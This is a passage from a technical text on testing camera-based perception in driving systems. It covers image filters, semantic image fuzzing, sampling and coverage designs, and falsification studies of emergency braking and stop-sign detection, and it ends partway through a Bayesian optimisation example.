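A cheaper way to get variety is to leave the scene alone and alter the finished image with a filter that adds noise, blur, brightness or artificial snow. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, collected 38 kinds of alteration from earlier research and dropped those that ruined the image, such as turning it upside down. They tested 32 on two driver-assistance networks, at five strengths each. (Zoom blur fell out of the trials because it took 96 milliseconds per frame, and the simulator allowed 33.)

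The first network, SegFormer, labels each pixel with a class such as road or car. Its score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area. Without a filter, it scored 0.66. The second, DAVE-2, steers and sets the throttle directly from the camera image. It drove ten roads in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, and finished all of them without a filter. The table gives averages over the five filter strengths.

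| Filter | SegFormer score | Roads finished, Udacity | Roads finished, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Brightness | 0.66 | 92% | 96% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| False colour | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Shifting the whole image | not tested | 20% | 64% |

Impulse noise was one of the two worst filters for SegFormer but had almost no effect on DAVE-2. Snow was nearly harmless to SegFormer, but it stopped DAVE-2 on most of the Udacity roads, though not on the Donkey Car roads. These results can't identify which filters are dangerous in general, so a team has to test the filters on its own network, preferably in more than one simulator.

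Lambertenghi and colleagues also ran both networks in weather that the simulator rendered as part of the scene. SegFormer scored 0.37 in rendered fog, against an average of 0.56 with the fog filter. On a second, harder set of roads, DAVE-2 finished 64% in normal light but only 21% under a moonlit sky. The brightness filter had barely affected it on the first set. The comparison is loose because the roads and the strengths of the effects differed, but it suggests that passing a test with a brightness filter is poor evidence that a network can drive at night.

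A physical reason to expect this is that the fog filter lowers contrast and saturation regardless of distance, while real fog hides distant cars first. A filter's strength also has no physical unit. The team set each maximum by eye, at the highest level where they could still make out the scene. "Fog, level 3" therefore doesn't correspond to any visibility in metres, so a tester can't tell whether it lies inside the ODD.

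An intermediate approach edits real photographs to change what they show. Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022), in *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, used a public set of street photographs in which people had already labelled every pixel. Their program cuts a car or pedestrian out of one photograph and pastes it into another at the same pixel position. Before pasting, it checks that the object would stand on the road, that the perspective roughly matches and that the brightness is similar. It then updates the labels, so the correct answer is known without more human work. Labelling such a photograph by hand takes over 90 minutes, while the program took about 0.6 seconds per pasted object.

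One study altered photographs to make 150,000 test images and ran five leading networks on all of them. A third of the images had an added car, a third had an added person, and a third had a recoloured car. A test counted as an inconsistency if the share of correctly labelled pixels fell by at least one percentage point compared with the original photograph. The tests produced 1,210 inconsistencies, from 884 of the images. Added cars caused 877, added people 280 and recoloured cars 53. In one case, an added pedestrian partly hid a bus, and the network relabelled the bus as a train. The two networks with the best benchmark scores had the most inconsistencies.

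Those numbers are inflated. When Woodlief and colleagues inspected the results by eye, they judged many of the images impossible, for example because a car stood on top of a person. For the two networks with the most failures, such images accounted for about half to two thirds of the drops of five points or more. The program also never adds shadows, and it can't place a car at a chosen distance because it copies the position from the source photograph. The weak effect of paint is useful for ranking parameters, but a particular colour might still cause trouble only in certain light.

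For the stopped car, it makes sense to use filters for faults that arise in the image itself, such as sensor noise, defocus and compression, and to change the scene for everything that happens in front of the lens. Testers can then use edited photographs to check whether a weakness found in rendered images also appears in real ones.

### Grid, random, Halton and lattice points

Suppose the team varies only distance, lateral position and sun height over the ranges above. The obvious plan is a grid with ten evenly spaced levels of each, which makes $10^3 = 1{,}000$ scenes. At one scene per second, the full grid takes about 17 minutes to run.

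Suppose the network fails when the car is inside a stretch 2 metres long and 10 centimetres wide, with the sun within a 5-degree band. That region is $\frac{2}{70} \times \frac{0.1}{2} \times \frac{5}{50} = \frac{1}{7000}$ of the whole space. The ten-level grid has points almost 8 metres and 22 centimetres apart, so it can easily miss the region. A thousand random scenes would have about a 13% chance of hitting it, and a 95% chance requires about 21,000. A grid fine enough to be certain of a hit needs 35 × 20 × 10 = 7,000 scenes. So with three parameters and a failure region of known size, a grid needs fewer scenes than random sampling.

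Testers don't know the size of the pocket, though, or which parameters matter. If sun height turns out to be irrelevant, the thousand-scene grid has tested only 100 combinations of distance and lateral position, ten times each, while a thousand random scenes would have tested 1,000 different ones. However, random points clump in some places and leave gaps in others.

Discrepancy is a measure of this unevenness. First rescale every parameter to run from 0 to 1. For any box $B$ with one corner at the origin, compare the share of the $N$ points that fall inside it with its volume. The discrepancy is the largest mismatch over all such boxes:

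$$D^*_N = \sup_{B} \left| \frac{\text{number of points in } B}{N} - \text{volume of } B \right|$$

Suppose a parameter ranges from 0 to 1 and is tested at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The interval from 0 to just past 0.4 contains all of the points but only about 0.4 of the range, so the discrepancy is 0.6. Testing at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 instead reduces it to 0.125.

A Halton sequence generates points with low discrepancy, using a different prime number as the base for each parameter. The value for point $n$ is found by writing $n$ in that base, reversing the digits and putting them after "0.". In base 2, the number 3 is 11, which becomes 0.11, or $\frac12 + \frac14 = \frac34$. In base 3, it is 10, which becomes 0.01, or $\frac19$. The first three points in bases 2, 3 and 5 are below, along with their values converted to the ranges for the stopped car. The distance, for instance, is 5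 metres plus 70 metres times the base-2 value.

| Point | Base 2 | Base 3 | Base 5 | Distance | Lateral position | Sun height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 40 m | −0.33 m | 10° |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 2/5 | 22.5 m | +0.33 m | 20° |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/9 | 3/5 | 57.5 m | −0.78 m | 30° |

Each new point tends to fall into a gap left by the earlier ones, so the team can stop whenever the budget runs out and still have even coverage. This works less well with many parameters. The ninth and tenth parameters use bases 23 and 29, and the first 22 points lie on a straight line when those two parameters are plotted against each other. Shuffling the digits in a fixed way largely removes this pattern.

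To build a lattice, the tester fixes the number of points $N$ in advance and steps through the space at a constant stride in each dimension, wrapping round at the edges. With strides $z_1, z_2, \dots$, point $i$ has the coordinates $i z_1/N,\ i z_2/N, \dots$, keeping only the part after the decimal point. Five points with strides 1 and 2 are (0, 0), (0.2, 0.4), (0.4, 0.8), (0.6, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.6), so five runs test five different distances and five different lateral positions. The strides must be chosen carefully, because strides of 1 and 1 would put all five points on the diagonal, and the car would always be farther right when it was farther away.

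When a tester is looking for a small pocket of failures, the size of the largest hole between test points matters more than discrepancy, which governs how accurately the tests estimate an average over the space. The ten-level grid in three dimensions has no large holes, yet its discrepancy is about 0.14 even with its points at the centres of their cells, which is worse than that of a typical random sample of the same size. Halton points do reasonably well on both measures, so they are a good default when the team doesn't yet know which parameters matter.

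### Ten parameters, and pairwise coverage

However the test points are arranged, the number needed grows rapidly with the number of parameters. Ten parameters with ten levels each make $10^{10}$ scenes, which would take about 317 years to run at one per second. A thousand computers would still need roughly four months to test a single version of the software. With so many parameters, a team can use earlier results to choose the next test, or it can aim to cover only some of the combinations.

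Pairwise coverage is a common form of the second option. It requires every value of each parameter to occur at least once with every value of every other parameter. Two parameters with ten values each have 100 pairs of values, and each test can contain only one of those pairs, so at least 100 tests are needed. Ten such parameters also need at least 100 tests. The test sets that practical tools produce are somewhat larger, but still in the hundreds.

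An example with two levels each for sun, road and paint needs four tests out of a possible eight:

| Test | Sun | Road | Paint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Dry | Dark |
| 2 | Low | Wet | Light |
| 3 | High | Dry | Light |
| 4 | High | Wet | Dark |

The four tests include every pair of low sun, a wet road and dark paint, but no test combines all three. A network that misses the car only when all three occur together would therefore pass every test. With ten parameters of ten levels each, there are 120,000 such three-way combinations, or triples, and 100 tests can cover at most 12,000 of them, a tenth. Since glare, reflection and paint plausibly interact, a team should cover triples at least for the light, the road surface and the car's appearance. Pairwise coverage also ignores values between the levels, so it is better suited to parameters with natural categories than to distance.

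### Situation coverage

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) objects to manufacturers citing the number of simulated miles as evidence. It argues that random testing, even over a very large number of miles, cannot show enough without a criterion for which situations the tests must include. Situation coverage attempts to supply that criterion. Testers divide the conditions around the vehicle into a grid of distinct situations and report which ones the tests have reached. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) lists situation coverage alongside scenario coverage and requirements coverage, and notes that testers can also count how often each situation has come up.

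When parameters are continuous, the space has to be divided into cells because, as ISO 34505 points out, the probability of one exact scene, such as the car at precisely 40 metres, is zero. Testers can estimate the probability of a cell such as "35 to 45 metres, low sun, wet road" from traffic data.

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to the camera itself. It sorts causes of degraded images into five groups and gives each cause two or three states, such as "normal", "low" and "high" for a scratched lens. Combining the states within each group gives 72 situations for manufacturing variation, 36 for ageing, 108 for use (impacts, dirt, scratches), 12 for the environment and 24 for interactions with other parts such as the windscreen. Each situation then becomes a condition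 in a requirement. For example, the network must locate pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away when the camera has a given combination of dirt and scratches.

This is a proposal whose expert judgements only illustrate the method, and the team didn't test any system. The five grids contain just 252 situations in total because states are combined only within each group. A scratched lens belongs to "use" and a saturated sensor to "environment", so no situation contains both, although low sun on a scratched lens is an obvious case to worry about. Multiplying the five grids together would include it, but would produce about 80 million situations. Shahbeigi and colleagues also describe a "high" level of scratching as one that impairs object detection, so by definition a network that keeps working can never have been tested at that level. It would be better to define the states by the size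 or number of the scratches.

A coverage figure also depends on which situations the team counts in the total. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle*, Proma, Vázquez and colleagues (2025) describe a warehouse vehicle's situation with four yes-or-no factors: a doorway, an obstacle, a person and another robot. These make 16 situations, to which they add the probabilities of moving from one to another and of failing in each. They remove situations that never occurred in testing from the final grid, and acknowledge that this can leave out rare but dangerous ones. Any grid built this way has full coverage because every situation left in it occurred in testing, so a safety argument should also give the number of situations before the removal.

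Even correctly measured coverage of 100% applies only to the listed parameters. An unlisted parameter still has a value in every test, usually the simulator's default. If the defaults are a clean windscreen and a car with its lights off, a million scenes that vary only distance, position and sun height will all keep those defaults. ISO 34503 acknowledges that in practice no ODD definition can cover everything that the real surroundings may contain.

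In a real example, the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into almost a dozen crashes in which a Tesla hit a parked emergency vehicle with its lights flashing, according to Woodlief and colleagues. This doesn't establish that the lights caused the crashes, but none of the six parameters listed for the stopped car would make a light flash, so the tests could not have shown whether flashing lights were a problem. ISO 34505 suggests crash databases as one source of scenarios, and a tester who had searched one after those crashes would have had good reason to add flashing lights to the list.

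## A worked example: distance, lateral position and brightness in an emergency-braking system

A network that misses a stopped car in one picture may not cause a crash, because the vehicle may have another sensor, or enough room to brake once a later picture shows the car. Varying only the pictures therefore finds misses without showing which of them matter, but varying everything in a full driving simulation takes far more runs. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2019), first presented in an earlier version at the 2017 NASA Formal Methods Symposium, combines the two approaches. (A cyber-physical system is a machine under software control, and "compositional" here means testing the vehicle and the network separately before joining them.) The networks it tested are long out of date, but the study is a good example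 to learn from because it has only four quantities to follow: the speed of the ego vehicle, the distance to the car ahead, that car's lateral position and the brightness of the picture.

### The braking system

The system under test is a model of a car with automatic emergency braking, built in Simulink, a common tool for simulating control systems. This car, called the ego vehicle, drives towards a stationary car. Within 30 metres, radar measures the distance between them. Beyond that, the system relies on a camera and an image classifier, a network that gives the whole image a single label without locating objects in it. If the classifier labels the image as showing a car ahead, the system goes into warning mode.

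In warning mode, the driver is supposed to brake. If the driver doesn't, the system switches to braking mode and slows the vehicle itself, and if it calculates that a crash is unavoidable, it brakes fully to soften the impact. It chooses between these modes using the speed, the distance and the time to collision. Because it expects the driver to brake first, it is a driver-assistance system and not an ADS, but in both, failing to detect a car in the camera image can affect braking.

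The requirement is again that the distance to the car ahead stays above zero. The robustness value of a run is therefore the smallest distance during that run, in metres, and it is negative if the simulated vehicle drove through the car.

Three inputs can vary: the starting speed, from 0 to 40 mph (64 km/h); the starting distance, from 0 to 60 metres; and the camera picture. A tester can easily step through the speeds and distances, but the pictures are harder to cover. Each picture has 1,000 by 600 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 1.8 million values between 0 and 255, and the number of possible pictures has more than four million digits. Nearly all of these pictures are noise that no camera on a road would record.

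### Two extreme classifiers

Dreossi and colleagues began by leaving the pictures out. They replaced the network with an imaginary classifier that is always right, assumed exact distance measurements, and simulated the approach from many combinations of speed and distance. They then did the same with a classifier that is always wrong, so it never reports the car. Neither simulation needs an image. Each starting point falls into one of these groups:

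| Always right | Always wrong | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | Stops | The vehicle doesn't need the classifier here |
| Stops | Collides | The outcome depends on the classifier |
| Collides | Collides | No classifier could prevent this crash |

The middle row is the region of uncertainty. If $U^+$ is the set of starting points that are safe with the perfect classifier and $U^-$ the set that are safe with the always-wrong one, then

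$$U_{\text{uncertain}} = U^+ \setminus U^-$$

which means everything in $U^+$ that is not also in $U^-$. The region can't extend below 30 metres, because the braking system doesn't consult the classifier there and the two simulations give the same result. (A starting point that was safe only with the always-wrong classifier would be a fourth group. It would mean that recognising the car made the vehicle crash, and the engineers would have to look for a fault in the braking logic.)

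Suppose a tester uses steps of 1 mph and 1 metre, which gives 41 × 61 = 2,501 starting points, and wants to try 20 lateral positions and 20 levels of brightness at each. Testing every combination takes about a million simulated drives. The two simulations without pictures take 5,002 drives, and if the region of uncertainty contains 300 starting points, the remaining work is 120,000 drives. These counts are only an illustration, but with a region of that size the tester could rule out nearly nine tenths of the work before generating any pictures.

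The method assumes that a real classifier, which is right in some frames and wrong in others, does no worse than one that is always wrong. That seems reasonable for a system that only has to detect whether there is a car ahead, but it's a poor assumption for a planner that works from a full object list. In the left-turn crash that Sadeghi and colleagues constructed, the other vehicle was missing from the list in only one frame, and the crash resulted from that omission combined with small position errors. Someone who had simulated only "vehicle always listed correctly" and "vehicle never listed" could have classed a starting point as safe and missed a crash of that kind.

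### A map of the classifier's mistakes

The next step tests the network on its own, without the vehicle. Dreossi and colleagues took a picture of a two-lane desert highway, placed a car on it, and varied three parameters, each scaled from 0 to 1: the car's lateral position (left to right), its distance (near to far) and the picture's brightness (dark to bright). Picture (0, 0, 0) shows a car on the left, close by, in a dark scene, and (1, 1, 1) shows one on the right, far away, in a bright scene. The three parameters define a cube of recognisable road scenes, which replaces the unmanageable space of all pictures.

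They used a lattice to spread 1,000 points evenly through the cube, then ran two classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, on the resulting pictures. Both were trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Each classified every picture as "car" or "no car".

They built an approximation of each network from these results by linear interpolation. Suppose AlexNet finds the car at lateral position 0.3, which counts as 1, and misses it at 0.4, which counts as 0. The approximation draws a straight line between the two, so its value at 0.37 is 0.3, and it predicts a miss because that is less than a half. The real version interpolates in three dimensions, between sample points that rarely line up along a single axis. If the approximation is too inaccurate, the algorithm adds more sample pictures and rebuilds it.

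To measure the approximation's accuracy, Dreossi and colleagues generated 300 new pictures at random and counted how often it disagreed with the network. It disagreed on 26 pictures for AlexNet, an error of 0.0867, and on 52 for Inception-v3, an error of 0.1733. These errors measure how closely the approximation matched each network, not how well the network recognised the car. Inception-v3 recognised the car more often than AlexNet did but was harder to approximate, probably because its mistakes were more scattered. One of them was a single missed picture surrounded by correct ones.

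AlexNet's mistakes formed a clearer pattern. It usually recognised a car in either lane but tended to miss one in the middle of the road. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that its training data may have included too few pictures of cars in that position. At a brightness of 0.2, the approximation predicted misses for lateral positions between 0.4 and 0.5.

### Back to the full system

The last step combines the two analyses to find suspect cases. Each pairs a starting point from the region of uncertainty with a picture, at the matching distance, in which the network fails to detect the car. The approximation only yields candidate pictures. It is wrong about AlexNet in roughly one case in twelve, so every candidate has to be tested with the real network and the complete vehicle model.

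The region of uncertainty included a start at 25 mph from 40 metres. On the picture scale, 40 metres corresponds to 0.2, so the tester picked the picture (0.5, 0.2, 0.2), which shows the car mid-road in a fairly dark scene. The simulated vehicle hit the car, with a robustness value of −24.60. The table gives Dreossi and colleagues' other results for AlexNet.

| Speed | Distance | Classifier at the start | Robustness value |
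|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | Misses the car, which is mid-road | −24.60 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Misses the car, which is mid-road | −23.86 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | Misses the car, which is mid-road | −24.38 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Finds the car, moved to the right | 9.09 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | Finds the car, moved to the left | 12.41 |
| 24 mph | 35 m | Misses the car | 7.40 |
| 25 mph | 45 m | Misses the car | 7.67 |
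| 28 mph | 50 m | Misses the car | 9.93 |

At 27 mph from 45 metres, moving the car sideways changed the result from a collision to a stop with 9 metres to spare. The vehicle model tracks only distance along the road, not lateral position, so the vehicle could not have driven past the car, and the sideways move changed only the picture. With speed, distance and brightness the same in both runs, the classifier's answer made the difference. This result is much more useful to a tester than a list of missed pictures.

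The values also suggest that the braking logic was at fault too. They fall into two groups, one between 7 and 13 metres and the other around −24, with nothing in between, whereas a vehicle that braked slightly too late would end up at −1 or −3. In the first collision the vehicle covered 40 + 24.60 = 64.6 metres, which takes 5.8 seconds at a steady 25 mph. The same calculation gives 5.7 seconds for the second collision and 5.8 for the third. The vehicle therefore seems to have continued at about its starting speed until the simulation ended, although the radar should have measured the car from 30 metres onwards. Stopping from 31 mph in 30 metres takes a deceleration of only 3.2 m/s², which is possible even on many wet roads. If so, retraining AlexNet would have hidden the braking problem without removing it.

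### Misses that made no difference

In the last three rows the classifier missed the car, but the vehicle still stopped. The starting point may lie outside the region of uncertainty, where the vehicle stops without any help from the classifier. If it lies inside, the classifier must have recognised the car later in the approach, because a classifier that stays wrong from there leads, by definition, to a collision. Either way, the vehicle could stop without the early warning it lost when the classifier missed one picture at 50 metres.

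Small differences in speed and distance separated the harmless misses from the harmful ones. When the system missed the car from 45 metres, the vehicle stopped in time at 25 mph but crashed at 27 mph. Missing the car from 50 metres was harmless even at 28 mph. Nobody could have identified the harmful misses from the pictures alone, and a team that only counted misses would have scored all six the same.

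Inception-v3's single isolated miss occurred at the point (0.1933, 0.0244, 0.4589), where the second number corresponds to a distance of 4.88 metres. The miss could not affect the outcome because the braking system uses radar at that range and ignores the classifier. The vehicle still hit the car from that distance at every starting speed from 4 to 40 mph, even with a perfect classifier. At 4 mph a real car could stop in that space by braking at only 0.33 m/s², so this again looks like a weakness of the model's braking.

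### A cow detector and two object detectors

For a second case study, Dreossi and colleagues used a driving simulator released by the online school Udacity. The car follows a fixed route while a network classifies the camera image as showing a cow on the road or not. If the result is a cow, the car brakes to a stop. They trained this network themselves on 800 road images, and its accuracy on another 200 was 0.95.

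They then varied the cow's lateral position by up to 4 metres to either side, the direction it faced, and the strength of the red in the image. The network's mistakes included a cluster of neighbouring scenes and an isolated one. When they ran the simulation with the scenes the network had got wrong, the car hit the cow in most of them. The car had no radar to fall back on, so a much larger share of the misses led to collisions. The case study is small and the network simple, but it shows that the 0.95 figure was a poor guide to whether the system was safe. That figure is an average over images like the training images, while the mistakes were concentrated in one part of the space, and a car that meets a cow under those conditions will probably fail every time.

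A companion paper, *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2017), applied the picture-testing step to networks that draw boxes around objects. The researchers pasted a picture of a Honda Civic into a photograph of a country road. Their program finds the vanishing point, where the edges of the road appear to meet, and moves the car along lines towards it, shrinking the car to keep the proportions believable. They varied lateral position, distance and contrast, and used a Halton sequence to generate 1,000 images.

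They ran two detectors on these images, SqueezeDet, designed for driving, and YOLO, a general-purpose one. For each image they recorded the confidence score and how well the reported box overlapped the true one. SqueezeDet generally scored well on both but had a blind spot for cars in the middle of the road towards the right. YOLO's scores fell with distance, and its blind spot was on the far left. AlexNet's weakness had been the middle of the road. A map of one network's mistakes therefore has little use for another network, or probably for the same network after retraining. They caution that a proper comparison of the two detectors would need many more cars and backgrounds.

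### Weak points of the braking study

The link between the vehicle and the pictures is the weakest part of the study. Dreossi and colleagues defined by hand which picture corresponds to each distance, and every pair of values they report fits a scale on which 1 stands for 200 metres. In a real camera image, a car at 40 metres is half as wide as one at 20. If the picture generator shrinks the car at a constant rate as it moves towards the vanishing point, as the companion paper's description suggests, then moving it from 20 to 40 metres reduces its width only from 90% to 80% of its width at the nearest position. The "40-metre" picture would then show a car far larger than a camera would record at that distance. A simulator that renders each scene from its geometry avoids this problem, and Dreossi and colleagues note that such a simulator could provide the link.

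The sampling is coarse on this scale. A thousand points in a cube are typically about 0.1 apart, which is 20 metres of distance. The braking system uses the classifier only between 30 and 60 metres, or 0.15 to 0.30 on the scale, so only about 150 of the thousand pictures fall in that range. The error of 0.0867 is an average over the whole cube, and the approximation may be better or worse between 30 and 60 metres.

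The test changes brightness with an image filter, so its results don't show how a low sun would affect the classifiers. The scene contains one stationary car on one road. The classifiers detect only whether a picture contains a car, but a driving system also needs to know whether that car is in its own lane. Dreossi and colleagues acknowledge that real vehicles combine cameras, radar and lidar and process continuous video, and that their analysis would have to be scaled up a great deal to handle this.

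The study also does not prove the vehicle safe in the cases where it found no failure. It proposes that the same division of labour could support such a proof. An engineer would prove the vehicle safe with the perfect classifier, do the same with the always-wrong one wherever possible, and then cover the whole region of uncertainty systematically. The last step is the obstacle because it requires showing that the network makes no mistake anywhere in the region, which 1,000 sample pictures can't do.

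### Recent detectors in fog, rain and darkness

AlexNet dates from 2012, and newer networks might not fail under such ordinary changes. Vassilev and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested five newer networks: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, DETR50, DETR101 and RT-DETR. The first two are fast detectors that process the image in a single pass, and the other three use the transformer design best known from language models. All five were trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. The ego vehicle approached a stop sign at a steady 30 mph in the CARLA simulator, which renders the weather as part of the scene.

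In the first set of tests, cloud, rain and fog each took the values 0%, 33% and 67% on CARLA's scale. The sun had three directions and three heights. The sign stood in the open, behind an ambulance that hid a little or more of it, or in front of a fire engine that made it hard to see. Combining all of these gives 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. A second set of 1,056 scenarios extended the weather settings to their extremes and added trees, bushes, graffiti and altered signs.

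To score a scenario, the team averaged the confidence of the five detectors at each distance, counting any confidence below 0.20 as zero. A scenario passed if the average reached 0.75 before the vehicle was 25.55 metres from the sign, the vehicle's stopping distance on a dry road, and did not fall below 0.75 afterwards. This is a demanding test. If four detectors detect the sign with a confidence of 0.9 and the fifth misses it, the average is 0.72 and the scenario fails, although a vehicle using any one of the four might have stopped.

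Of the five weather settings, fog and the height of the sun had the largest effect. For YOLOv8, more fog lowered the average confidence whether or not anything hid the sign, and results varied most when thick fog coincided with the lowest sun. That lowest setting was 10 degrees below the horizon, so the finding applies mainly to darkness and is little evidence about driving into a low sun. Vassilev and colleagues ranked the conditions largely by how widely the confidence scores spread. They recognise that the spread is also small when all the detectors miss the sign, so this ranking could place the very worst conditions too low.

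They describe in detail eight simulated runs that were picked because they went badly. The runs therefore can't be used to estimate how often failures occur, but they are still worth comparing with each other. In four of them, the same ambulance partly hid the sign.

| Conditions, with the sign partly hidden | Distance at which average confidence reached 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Clear, daylight | 13.5 m |
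| Heavy rain, night | 12.5 m |
| Heavy rain and some cloud, daylight | 11 to 12 m |
| Cloud, rain and fog, night | 11 to 12 m |

With nothing in the way and clear weather, the average passed 0.75 well before 25.55 metres. The ambulance alone delayed this until 13.5 metres, and adding bad weather delayed it by only another metre or two. Part of the ambulance's effect may be geometric, because no detector can report a sign before enough of it comes into view. Fog may be the worst kind of weather, but the obstruction had a far larger effect than any weather in these runs, and a tester who varied only the weather would have missed it.

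Three other runs used a sign with altered colour, contrast and texture, and nothing hiding it.

| Fog | Height of the sun | Average confidence at 25.55 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75° | 0.40 |
| None | −10° | 0.40 |
| 71% | 10° | 0.02 |

The altered sign caused a failure even in perfect light. Removing the daylight made no difference at that distance, while adding thick fog, with the sun low but still up, reduced the average almost to zero. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the result without daylight partly to sun glare, which is hard to reconcile with a sun below the horizon and with the identical figure when the sun was at 75 degrees. In both runs without fog, the confidence also rose and fell repeatedly. In the run without daylight, it reached 0.82 at about 20 metres, dropped to 0.40 at 17 metres and settled only at about 8 metres. At 30 mph the vehicle travels from 17 to 8 metres in two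 thirds of a second, so tracking software might well maintain the detection over that interval, but the team scored each frame without a tracker.

The team also made two runs with a real car and a human driver, with a person standing in front of part of the sign. At 10 mph, average confidence was above 0.75 from about 28 metres, fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at around 10 metres, and recovered by 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. At 25 mph, it stayed near zero until the car was inside its stopping distance of 19 metres, and passed 0.75 only at about 13 metres. Late detection and sudden drops in confidence had both appeared in simulation, and the team treats this as qualitative support. The two runs can't establish why detection was so much worse at the higher speed. Motion blur is one possible cause, and the team points out that CARLA's cameras produce clear images even at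 high speed.

This study has much better images and newer networks than the braking study, but it lacks the step that separated harmful misses from harmless ones. The simulated vehicle never brakes in response to the detectors' output, and the stopping distance is only a rough substitute. Under the team's criterion, a scenario passes if average confidence first reaches 0.75 at 30 metres and stays at or above that level. But it fails if confidence reaches 0.75 farther out, dips below it at 35 metres and recovers by 26 metres, when the vehicle could still stop in time.

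Testing every combination also limited how finely the team could vary conditions. With three levels of fog, they can't tell whether detection worsens steadily between 33% and 67% or drops sharply at some point. Ten levels of each weather setting would have raised the number of scenarios from 972 to 400,000. Vassilev and colleagues call this the most basic limitation of their design and suggest either more efficient random sampling or a search that starts from conditions already known to cause trouble.

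## Searching for failures when there are many parameters

A search algorithm uses earlier results to choose the next test, whereas a full sweep runs every combination regardless of the results. Suppose the ego vehicle stops 20 metres short of the stopped car at noon but only half a metre short when the sun is at 20 degrees. The next test should probably have a low sun, but a sweep will spend just as many runs on noon. Using earlier results matters most when there are too many combinations to sweep, as with the 400,000 weather combinations that a finer version of the stop-sign study would have needed.

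### The loop

The tester simulates a scene with parameters $x$, computes the robustness value $\rho(x)$ of the run, and passes both to an algorithm that proposes the next $x$. The loop repeats until the budget runs out. In effect the algorithm is trying to solve

$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x} \rho(x)$$

but it doesn't have to reach the true minimum, because any $x$ with $\rho(x) < 0$ is a counterexample. VerifAI, an open-source toolkit from the University of California, Berkeley, runs this loop on scenes written in Scenic. The tester can switch between random sampling, Halton points and several of the search methods below without rewriting the scene.

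The loop only works if the robustness value changes as runs get closer to failure. In the emergency-braking study by Dreossi and colleagues, the reported runs ended either well short of the car or far beyond it, with no near misses to guide a search algorithm. A tester can often get a smoother score from the same run, for example by recording the distance at which the car first entered the object list.

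The search also needs a starting point. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) started from a covering array, which extends pairwise coverage to combinations of three or more parameters. In its main scenario, a pedestrian steps out in front of a parked car, and the ego vehicle detects objects with a camera and the SqueezeDet network. The scenario had 13 parameters, including the speeds of the vehicle and pedestrian, the model of the parked car, and the colours of the car and the pedestrian's clothes, and the covering array had 195 tests.

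For each requirement, they started from the passing tests with the lowest robustness values and searched further by simulated annealing, for up to 300 more simulations. Simulated annealing makes small random changes to the parameters. It keeps every change that lowers the robustness value and occasionally keeps one that raises it, so the search can escape a local minimum.

| Requirement | Failures among the 195 array tests | Further failures found by the search |
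|---|---|---|
| No collision | 67 | 5 |
| Detect a visible object within a set time | 65 | 8 |
| No collision shortly after a detection or position error | 67 | 12 |

A third of the array's tests failed, while the search needed about 60 simulations per additional collision. The search was at a disadvantage because it deliberately started from tests that had passed, and it found five collisions from seven starting points. But Tuncali and colleagues did not run 300 random tests for comparison, so the experiment can't establish that following the robustness value helped. In a second scenario, a left turn across the path of a car running a red light, the search found a violation of the last requirement after 58 simulations. The ego vehicle had misjudged the other car's position and so predicted no collision until it was too late to brake.

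### Bayesian optimisation

If one simulation takes several minutes, it's worth using a few seconds of computation to choose the next one well. Bayesian optimisation fits a surrogate to the results so far. The surrogate is a fast statistical model that predicts a robustness value, with an uncertainty, for every point not yet tested. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which assumes that nearby points have similar values. An acquisition rule then uses the predictions and uncertainties to choose the next point to simulate.

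Suppose only the sun's height varies, from 0° to 50°. Unknown to the tester, the stopped car's rear window reflects the sun into the camera when the sun is near 25°. Before any test, the tester assumes a robustness value of about 5 metres, with a standard deviation of 3, and a correlation between the values at heights $x$ and $x'$ of

$$r(x, x') = e^{-(x-x')^2/200}$$

This is 0.61 for heights 10° apart and almost zero for heights 30° apart. The first two tests, at 10° and 40°, give 2 and 7 metres, which is 3 below and 2 above the assumed value. They are too far apart to influence each other much, so the prediction $\mu$ and its standard deviation $s$ are approximately

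$$\mu(x) \approx 5 - 3\,r(x,10) + 2\,r(x,40), \qquad s(x) \approx 3\sqrt{1 - r(x,10)^2 - r(x,40)^2}$$

A common acquisition rule picks the point with the lowest $\mu - 2s$, roughly the worst value that is still plausible there. At 0° the prediction is 5 − 3 × 0.61 = 3.2 metres and the standard deviation 2.4, so the bound is −1.6. The table gives the bound at other heights, with candidates every 5°. (From the third test on, the tests do influence each other, and the software solves a small set of linear equations. Heights above 30° never come close to being the lowest.)

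| Sun height | Bound after two tests | After three | After four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | **−1.6** | tested: 4.0 | |
| 5° | −0.5 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 15° | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| 20° | −1.3 | **−1.2** | tested: 0.5 |
| 25° | −0.7 | −0.7 | **−0.4** |
| 30° | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

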